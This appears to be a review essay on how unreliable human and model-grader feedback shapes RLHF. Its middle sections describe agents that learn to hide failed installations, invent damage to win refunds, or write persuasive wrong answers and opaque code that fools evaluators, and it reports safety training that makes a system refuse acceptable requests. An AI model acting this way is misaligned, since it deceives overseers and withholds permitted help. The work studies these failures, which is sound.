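The categories are still useful because each needs a different remedy. Suppose an evaluator chooses A in three out of four contexts, depending on what catches their attention. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a lead of 1.10 points for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. But if an evaluator has no opinion, averaging their answers won't reveal a preference.

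### Are inconsistent evaluators more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent annotators also differ in their average ratings, which does more damage than errors scattered evenly around the same average. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings averaging 13.2 points lower than those of the more consistent half. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65.

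The team measured inconsistency differently for this result, without using repeated or reworded prompts. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

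A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary as much within a theme as across all the prompts. People's ratios averaged below 1, so their ratings were somewhat consistent within themes.

But prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 will get a low ratio, while someone who gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about avoiding the risks will probably get a higher ratio and a lower average harm rating. The measure may therefore count some careful distinctions as inconsistency, and that alone could produce the link with permissiveness.

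Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Both figures are hard to reconstruct. The 13 points are the gap in mean ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half should raise the overall average by only about half as much.

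They repeatedly sampled five people for each prompt and took the majority verdict, using 50 on the harm scale as the cut-off. In an appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they sampled only the more consistent half of people, and for 11 when they sampled only the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Some verdicts on divisive prompts would flip by chance in samples of five, so it would help to know how many change when sampling only a random half.

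Even if the 18.6% is correct, it doesn't show that the remaining labels are better. If consistent people are also stricter, removing everyone else makes the standard stricter, so the developer changes the policy while appearing only to clean the data. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, which they call an open question.

Recruiting different annotators wouldn't be an easy solution either. Their education, income, politics, experience of toxic content and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008).

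### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing statistical methods, such as estimating how reliable each annotator is, aren't enough. A missing opinion, an improvised one and a misunderstood task need different treatment, which they say a single noise model can't provide. This is persuasive, at least where a developer can tell the cases apart. They also argue that inconsistency leans towards permissive ratings, so it won't average out, but that claim depends on how sound their theme-based measure is.

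Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, though someone can pass an attention check and still not care where they put the slider for a greeting.

On cost, they argue that even a small set of repeated questions would reveal something about label quality. They concede more to people who think that RLHF already works well enough, or that it will matter less as developers train on tasks whose answers software can check. They write that human judgements remain central to safety training, but that it is an open question how common these problems are elsewhere and how much they affect finished models.

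### Disagreement that isn't noise

Evaluators can disagree with each other even when each is consistent. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that preserve each person's judgement. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response in about 12,000 pairs. The study counted a pair as divided if people disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. By this standard, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

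The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and looked for causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth in each. Errors in the responses, which some evaluators might miss or consider unimportant, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

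The researchers inferred these causes from the responses, and three of them who sorted the same examples agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6). They also can't tell from the data whether a preference is lasting or temporary. An evaluator who picked the shorter answer may always prefer short answers, or may have been in a hurry that day. Ghafouri and colleagues would question whether that person has any preference about length. Showing the same people the same pairs a month later would reveal how much of the disagreement lasts.

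Training often hides the disagreement because developers usually keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-one vote has the same effect on the reward model as a four-to-nil vote. Zhang and colleagues tried training on every label instead, but the benefit didn't carry over to new pairs. They tested whether a small gap between the reward model's scores for two responses could identify seriously divided pairs. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, whether trained on majority choices or on all the labels.

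Another type of reward model, which predicts ratings on a five-point scale, also rated one response well above the other even when people disagreed. Its ratings differed by an average of 1.57 points when people agreed on which response was better, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts both an average score for each response and the spread around it. Suppose two pairs of responses each have an average difference of zero. If individual differences in the first pair have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 68% of people are within half a point of zero, which the researchers treat as a tie. If the standard deviation in the second pair is 2, only 20% are that close to zero, and 23% strongly prefer each response. A model with a single score for each response would not distinguish the general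 indifference in the first pair from the strong disagreement in the second.

The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted people's choices as accurately as the ordinary models. A version that predicted the full distribution of ratings scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing, but it would still miss many pairs on which people disagreed.

In the refund example, the developer could tell from a wide spread of judgements that the evaluators disagree about the invented story, but not whether they hold different values or answered different questions. Whether the minority made an error depends on what the developer hired the evaluators to do.

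An AI judge doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref, and it named a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. When people were divided over a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer decides that a system should refuse whenever some evaluators object, such a judge will often give the system lower scores for following that policy.

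### What the evaluator can't see

Evaluators can all agree and still be wrong, because they saw only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effects of training in this situation. In one of its examples, an agent installs software for a user, and the evaluator sees only a log of the commands' output. The agent can discard error messages, so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. An evaluator who sees no error doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If they think a hidden failure is unlikely, they will prefer the clean log to one with an error, and the agent will learn to hide its errors.

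Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators estimate how good events they can't see directly probably were, then choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF treats these estimates as the real values, so it trains the system to do whatever looks best to them.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen with the refund. Suppose an evaluator values an honest refund at 10, a dishonest refund at −10 and no refund at zero, but can see only whether the money arrived. If they believe that 80% of refunds are honest, any refund looks worth

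0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

An agent that lies and gets the refund 90% of the time then scores 5.4 on average, while an honest agent that gets it 60% of the time scores 3.6. The real averages are −9 and 6. A more suspicious evaluator wouldn't solve the problem, because if they believe most refunds are dishonest, every refund looks bad to them and the agent scores best by never getting one.

Lang and colleagues identify two ways for training to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system makes evaluators overestimate its performance more, as the lying agent does. In overjustification, it sacrifices too much to give them accurate information. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, a refund agent might send the customer every message it exchanged with the shop to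 make sure it gets credit for its honesty.

They prove that if training on such feedback favours a worse behaviour over the truly best one, at least one of these two problems must be present. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same screen, and that training has unlimited data and finds the behaviour with the highest score.) The argument starts from an identity that holds for any behaviour:

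apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The behaviour that training selects looks better to evaluators than the best behaviour but is actually worse. Compared with the best behaviour, evaluators must therefore overestimate it more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification. Both terms describe the effect on evaluators' estimates and don't require the system to intend anything.

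### Correcting for what evaluators believe

If a developer knew what evaluators believed when they answered, training could take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues show that the developer could sometimes work out what evaluators value, and that small errors about their beliefs would cause only small errors about their values.

In other cases, the feedback doesn't contain enough information. The refund evaluator's choices show only that a refund looks worth 6. That fits someone who values honest refunds at 10 and dishonest ones at −10, but also someone who values honest refunds at 5 and dishonest ones at 10, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 is also 6. Even a developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly couldn't tell from these choices whether the evaluator hates lying or prefers it. Adding a few evaluators who could read the messages to the shop would help, but adding more with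 the same screen would not.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four versions of their software examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Training that took those beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three versions, while ordinary training found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback wasn't enough to fully determine the evaluator's values.

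Real evaluators' beliefs would be much harder to specify, because they differ from person to person and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events inside a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about, which for the refund might be whether the agent's message was true. They also suggest combining many easily collected judgements based on partial information with a few based on full information, which take more effort. Evaluators could also question the system about what it did, but this requires a way to extract the information the system has and translate it into terms people understand.

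### When training makes the errors worse

Even if the screen shows everything, evaluators may not have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could exploit this. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, either to write programs or to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers. People then judged outputs from before and after training.

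Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers used two different reward models for the questions and a simple automatic reward for the programs. In all three cases, people approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong output.

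| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with the reward model that learned from judgements of similar answers. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been more accurate. A majority vote would probably be wrong even more often. If all the questions were equally difficult and the evaluators' errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong about 63% of the time.

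The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the model's work from after training, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

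The evaluators' comments and the model's outputs suggest how training changed the answers. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more coherent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

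Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. These models did become more accurate, and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect rewards were the cause, since the training procedure produced real improvement when the reward was accurate. More careful labelling might not have prevented the problem, because the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

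The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback because its reward used no human judgements. The reward imitated the evaluators' habit of running a couple of simple tests. The imitation was fairly good, with a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. The experiments also covered only two tasks, used models that are small and old by current standards, and asked evaluators to judge correctness, not permissibility. Despite the paper's title, they don't show that the models were trying to mislead people.

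If the same thing happens with judgements of permissibility, an agent trained by evaluators who reject implausible stories about damaged goods could learn to tell plausible stories instead. An agent can learn to exploit evaluators' mistakes even when their error rate stays the same. In these experiments, however, the error rate rose, so a developer who had measured it before training would have been too optimistic about the finished system.

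## What makes the feedback more consistent, and does that make it more correct?

Researchers have made evaluators more consistent by training them to judge in one way, rewording the question, and splitting a broad rule into several narrow ones. Checking whether the labels also become more correct is harder, because somebody has to know the right answer. One team avoided this problem by inventing a game and telling the evaluators exactly what everything in it was worth.

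### Teaching people how to compare

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare short clips of a van driving around a grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and one for each coin it picked up. It lost 50 for hitting a sheep and one or two for most moves. The evaluators learned these values and practised driving before judging any clips. The learning algorithm received only their choices between clips.

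People who know the points can still compare two unfinished journeys in different ways. One is by partial return, the points scored during the clip. Another is by regret, which measures how much the driving decisions cost compared with the best possible driving:

regret = best total possible at the start − best total still possible after the clip

Both totals cover the whole journey, so the second includes the points scored in the clip.

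Suppose each move costs a point, each coin earns a point once, and the destination is five moves away. The best possible total is 45. In one clip, the van drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin on each. Its partial return is 0, but it is now eight moves from the destination and can finish with at most 42, so its regret is 3. In the other clip, the van drives three moves towards the destination. Its partial return is −3, but it can still finish with 45, so its regret is 0. Someone comparing the clips would therefore prefer the first if they judged by partial return and the second if they judged by regret.

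Most RLHF algorithms treat people's choices as judgements of partial return, using each clip's total reward as its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. If an evaluator instead judges by regret and picks the direct route, such an algorithm will learn a negative reward for coins, because the two clips' totals differ only by the coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of making people's choices better match either partial return or regret. In the first experiment, they displayed the chosen quantity beside each clip without telling people to use it. This is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate the quantity would already know the rewards that training is supposed to discover. In the second, they taught people to work out the quantity, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which path had the higher "score so far" or "biggest possible final score".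 In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table gives the share of choices that matched each standard, without and with the intervention. For the last column, the researchers learned rewards from the choices and checked how often a van following those rewards drove almost perfectly, compared with a van trained on the control group's choices.

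| Intervention | Standard | People (with / without) | Choices matching the standard | Significant? | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Quantity displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Better |
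| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
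| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

Displaying the quantity and training people both had clear effects in the original game. In a new game about a spaceship, with different rewards, the training in partial return still worked but the training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a demanding calculation and then a second game tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret 73% of the time.

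Rewording the question did less, moving choices significantly towards partial return but not towards regret. The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a sensible decision could turn out badly. Regret depends only on the decision, whereas "change in expected return" also counts where the van ended up. The researchers wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider both the points scored and the van's final position. The question did not move choices significantly towards change in expected return, but it did move them significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making, which was meant to move choices towards regret, had no significant effect. The researchers had chosen that question by a vote among themselves, so even people who think hard about wording can mispredict its effect.

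These experiments were small. Each person in the training and question experiments judged 50 pairs, and the statistical tests treated every judgement as a separate observation, although each group had only nine or ten people. One or two people with unusual habits could have produced some of the smaller differences. The researchers also discarded data from 33 of the 60 people in the first question experiment and 19 of the 49 in the first training experiment, because they failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in a crash. The training exclusions removed only one of the 11 people trained in regret but nine of the 19 in each of the other two groups, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

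The results for learned rewards are even less certain, because the researchers compared curves by eye. In the new game, training people in regret improved the rewards even though their choices were no closer to regret than before, which is hard to explain. Training in partial return made the rewards worse in the original game, although the paper concludes that all the training improved them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed that failure partly to the pairs people had compared. If every move were worth one point more, two three-move clips would each gain three points and the gap between them would stay the same. Choices between such clips therefore can't establish whether moving earns or loses points, and a van rewarded for moving has no incentive to arrive. Pairs in which one van reaches the destination early solve this problem, but the dataset had too few of them. The learned rewards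 improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with labels they had calculated themselves. So evaluators can follow the algorithm's assumptions closely and still not provide all the information it needs.

All these experiments relied on a table of points that everyone had learned, but no such table exists for lying to shops. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their interventions as changing how people express their values without changing the values themselves, which is plausible when the researchers have supplied the values. If a developer trained evaluators to judge the refund agent by its "decision-making", the training might help them express a view they already held or give them a new one, and their labels would look the same in both cases.

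### Narrower rules

A developer can also make judgements more consistent by asking evaluators narrower questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, did this for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions and cited evidence from the web. They divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each evaluator saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it and then said whether they had succeeded. In a separate task, evaluators chose the best of several replies. The team trained Sparrow on both kinds of judgement.

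In a test of whether narrow rules helped, people judged the same conversations against specific rules about harm and against one general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Two people judged each conversation on each rule. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule.

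The rules also directed people's attention. Evaluators looking for harm in general rarely tried to get financial advice out of the chatbot, even though their instructions listed it as an example. Those given a rule about financial advice tried it and often succeeded.

Keeping the rules separate also improved automatic detection of violations. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to predict violations rule by rule and another to predict only whether a conversation broke any rule. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the rule-by-rule classifier scored 0.85 and the other 0.77. With half the data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. Both classifiers learned from the same human judgements, so the advantage came from recording which rule each judgement was about.

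When people tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Sparrow did no better than earlier versions on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. To spare the evaluators, Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules. They also suspected that many of the people choosing the best reply had never seen the rules and so sometimes rewarded replies that broke them.

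But a list of rules can miss things. In 566 conversations, people who tried to provoke harm in general found at least 19 cases that no specific rule covered. Suppose the refund agent's developer has a rule against inventing damage, and the agent falsely claims that the parcel never arrived. Evaluators will all agree, correctly, that the agent did not break the rule. If they were asked a more general question about the agent's behaviour, they would probably disagree more, but somebody might object to the lie.

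Other faults appear only across many conversations. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes every time and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, where zero means no bias, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after training. Adding more rules isn't a complete answer either, because Glaese and colleagues had to limit each person to five rules per conversation.

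### Rules for a model to check

A language model doesn't get tired after five rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave this job to a model at OpenAI. They broke a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains an apology, refuses, or criticises the user. A language model acting as a grader estimated the probability that each statement was true. The training reward added these estimates, each with its own weight, to the score from an ordinary reward model:

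total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × (probability that statement 1 is true) + w₂ × (probability that statement 2 is true) + …

The team set the weights so that good replies scored higher than bad ones under the policy. The helpfulness score still came from human comparisons, so the grader replaced people only for judgements about safety.

Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem caused by vague instructions. When evaluators ranked replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. The evaluators could easily have agreed on this preference, and the label would still have been wrong for many users.

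They compared three systems. For the final test, researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which system had written them.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

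The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights unsafe replies and needless refusals equally. By this measure, adding human safety labels was worse than doing nothing about safety. But a developer who thinks unsafe replies are more than about four and a half times as bad as needless refusals would prefer the system trained on human labels.

That system's caution wasn't necessarily the evaluators' fault. They had worked with similar guidelines for months, and as with the van, their individual judgements could be right even if the data as a whole trained the system to behave wrongly. The first system trained on their labels refused every acceptable request in the test, which the researchers traced to having too few examples of refusals that evaluators had ranked low. After they corrected the data, the final system still refused about 15% of acceptable requests.

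The results also depended heavily on which model did the grading. On 518 replies that the researchers had labelled, the smallest model judged the statements correctly 43.8% of the time and the largest 93.6%. The researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions using those same replies, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower.

Later systems, including OpenAI's safe-completion training and RedNote's search model, still combine written standards with automated scoring, but the standards have changed. For some requests, Mu and colleagues' example policy ranked a brief apology and refusal highest, whereas safe-completion training also rewards explanations and safe alternatives. A grader that applied the older policy perfectly might mark down replies with explanations and alternatives for being too long.

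### Do model graders avoid the wording problem?

Model graders are also sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 of them on 880 items, asking each question in two ways. For example, one version asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other "Is the following statement accurate?" Graders also give different answers to an identical question from time to time, so the researchers asked each version twice and calculated

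cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of the same wording − agreement between the two wordings

If a grader agrees with itself 97% of the time when the wording stays the same but only 90% of the time when it changes, rewording lowers agreement by seven percentage points. This calculation is misleading for very erratic graders. If a grader agrees with itself only 60% of the time on the same wording, rewording can't lower its agreement much further, so it can appear insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from graders that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time.

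Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practically meaningful effect. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Within a family of models, larger ones weren't reliably more stable.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem in a much smaller test. It asked two small OpenAI models ten questions, repeating each question 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions. The majority verdict was the same under both instructions on eight of the ten questions for one model and seven for the other.

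Graders can also be too insensitive to wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria for judging replies in health conversations. A grader that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but the grader they tested did so in only 16.8% of cases for one set of replies and 32.2% for another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand, but this is unlikely to explain such low figures. A grader that mostly ignores the criteria could look very stable in a test like *JudgeSense*.

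*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews this research and adds that a classifier could predict a grader's verdicts well above chance from the text of the criterion alone. Criteria containing words such as "not" tended to get negative verdicts. This matters for permissibility because rules about what an agent may do are often prohibitions with conditions and exceptions. A grader might judge the same letter differently under "The agent must not make false claims" and "The agent's claims are true."

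How well graders agree with people depends on the task. Shayegani and colleagues' AI judge matched the human majority for about 94% of labels, while the one in *SHARD* did so for 76% on helpfulness. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a grader can agree with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items when the question changes. For example, a grader and a group of people might both approve 70 out of 100 refund letters under each of two wordings of the question, but the grader might approve ten letters only under the first wording and ten others only under the second.

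Two other papers test models' own answers to normative questions, not their work as graders. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) described pairs of equally qualified people to six models and asked who was likely to get the better outcome and who should get it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, where zero means that a model treated the pair equally just as often under both questions. GPT-5.5's score rose to about zero when the researchers removed an instruction to pick one candidate. Removing single words from a simpler version of the questions moved scores by up to 0.46. When the models had to choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whichever came first.

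The other paper, *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), examines a test question that combines two judgements, much like the "good" button. Models say whether everyday behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is correct when the rule supplied with the story is irrelevant to it, but the models aren't told this. A model therefore has to decide whether the rule applies and whether the person followed it, and give one answer for both. When asked separate questions, the two most advanced models distinguished the two decisions, but the five small models still tended to say that a rule didn't apply when the behaviour was unacceptable.

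A single grader's mistakes are also systematic. If it misreads "damaged packaging", the same mistake enters every label on that kind of letter.

### A check that a developer could run

A developer can measure how much the question's wording and the screen layout affect the labels before training on them. For the refund agent, the developer could start with 1,000 transcripts and combine two wordings with two layouts to make four versions. The developer would then assign evaluators to versions at random and collect three judgements of every transcript under each version.

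To measure how often evaluators change their minds, the developer has them judge some transcripts again in the same version a week or two later. The developer also compares pairs of evaluators. If two people using the same version agree 78% of the time and two people using different versions agree 70% of the time, the versions account for about eight points of disagreement. The developer then compares approval rates to see whether evaluators approve more often in one version or whether the differences go both ways.

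Every version should let evaluators answer "unsure", and the developer should report how often they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers, and Glaese and colleagues discarded "unsure" ones. This is reasonable for some purposes, but it can make agreement look higher than it is. Suppose evaluators agree on 90% of judgements about 80 easy transcripts and 55% of judgements about 20 hard ones, so overall agreement is 83%. If everyone answers "unsure" to the hard ones and the developer drops those answers, agreement rises to 90% even though no one's judgement has improved.

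An "unsure" button also tempts people to avoid decisions they could make. When Singh and colleagues explained what "neither" meant, the models got better at recognising an irrelevant rule, by 33 percentage points when the prompt included the rule. But their accuracy on stories with a clear answer fell by 13 points. People may react differently, so the developer should include some easy transcripts and count how often people mark them "unsure".

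Next, the developer can train a reward model on the labels from each of the four versions and use the models to score the same new transcripts. Training results vary by chance, so each version needs several training runs. If the scores for honest and dishonest letters differ between versions, the developer can train full systems on the two most different versions and ask experienced reviewers, with the whole record and plenty of time, to judge what those systems do. The reviewers should use a different answer format from the one used in training, as Bansal and colleagues' results suggest.

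The check is expensive because it needs 12,000 labels instead of 3,000, plus 1,200 more if evaluators repeat a tenth of them. At two minutes per label and $15 an hour, the rate Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay, all 13,200 labels would cost $6,600, compared with $1,500 for 3,000. If each transcript takes nine minutes, as the programs did in Wen and colleagues' study, the cost rises to nearly $30,000, excluding reviewers and computing. A developer could save money by giving each version a different random quarter of the transcripts, but would then learn only about average differences and not about particular letters.

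Detecting a small effect takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 60% to 55%, a developer needs about 1,500 independent labels per version, and for a fall from 60% to 58%, about 9,500. The real numbers would be higher, because labels from the same person or about the same transcript aren't independent. The results also apply only to the versions tested, so a new task or a redesigned screen may require another check.

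A test of consistency can itself be flawed. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* partly because one of its supposedly equivalent questions swapped the meanings of the answers, which made every grader look less stable. The correct option also always came first, so a grader that always chose the first option would have scored perfectly.

The same kind of check takes very little effort with model graders. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives each pair of answers to five graders in both orders and under three sets of criteria, which produces 30 judgements per pair. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores the same answer under five similar instructions and has a model predict, from an instruction alone, whether its score will match at least three of the five. If the predictions are good, developers could avoid unusual wordings without testing every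 one, though the most typical wording isn't necessarily the most accurate.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

An interface can make evaluators agree on something false or unacceptable, which is an objection to all these methods. Suppose that, in the refund example, a developer trains evaluators to treat anything the customer didn't forbid as allowed. The customer never mentioned lying, so all the evaluators now approve of the invented damage (B), up from 40%. B would then win under every rule for combining effectiveness and permissibility. The training would also have removed the disagreement that might have helped the developer notice the problem.

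Bellibatlu and colleagues state the same limit for graders. A grader that gets every item wrong, but in the same way under both wordings, gets a perfect score on their measure. They designed it this way to measure stability separately from accuracy.

Consistency is still worth having. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, random error limits how closely a score can follow what it is supposed to measure:

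highest possible correlation with the right answer = √reliability

If the labels' reliability is 0.49, their correlation with the right answer can't exceed 0.70. Raising reliability to 0.81 raises that limit to 0.90. But even perfectly reliable labels can have any correlation with the right answer, including zero.

Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide some evidence that people will follow a standard they don't fully accept. After the first training experiment, the people trained in partial return rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better. They averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), yet 75.5% of their choices followed that standard. Those trained in regret averaged 6.3. The partial-return group's choices also produced poor rewards, but this was at least partly because of the missing pairs, so it doesn't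 show that following a disliked standard damages training.

More agreement is useful when evaluators are applying a company's policy, but if the goal is to learn what the public thinks, training them to agree hides real disagreement. Training also can't give evaluators opinions they don't have, although it can make their labels look as if they all had one.

A developer can look for false agreement by including transcripts whose facts are known, such as letters written by an agent that had been told the goods were fine. If evaluators confidently call those letters honest, something is wrong with the screen or the instructions. This method doesn't work for values, because no record can show how bad it is to lie to a shop. For values, the developer can show evaluators two versions of a question that led to different verdicts and ask which verdict they stand by. With one more question, the developer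 can also ask whether they accept the standard they have been applying, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. Adding a broad question to the narrow rules lets evaluators report a lie that the rules don't mention.

Discussion can also reveal mistakes that people voting separately would miss. Glaese and colleagues reproduce their own discussion of a conversation in which a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. Sparrow declined and said that it was "clearly not a male". One author objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed that the reply was good. Then another noticed that Sparrow had failed to make clear that it had no gender. If they had voted after the first correction, they would probably have approved the reply. But people who discuss a case can also talk each other into a mistake, and their labels are no longer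 independent.
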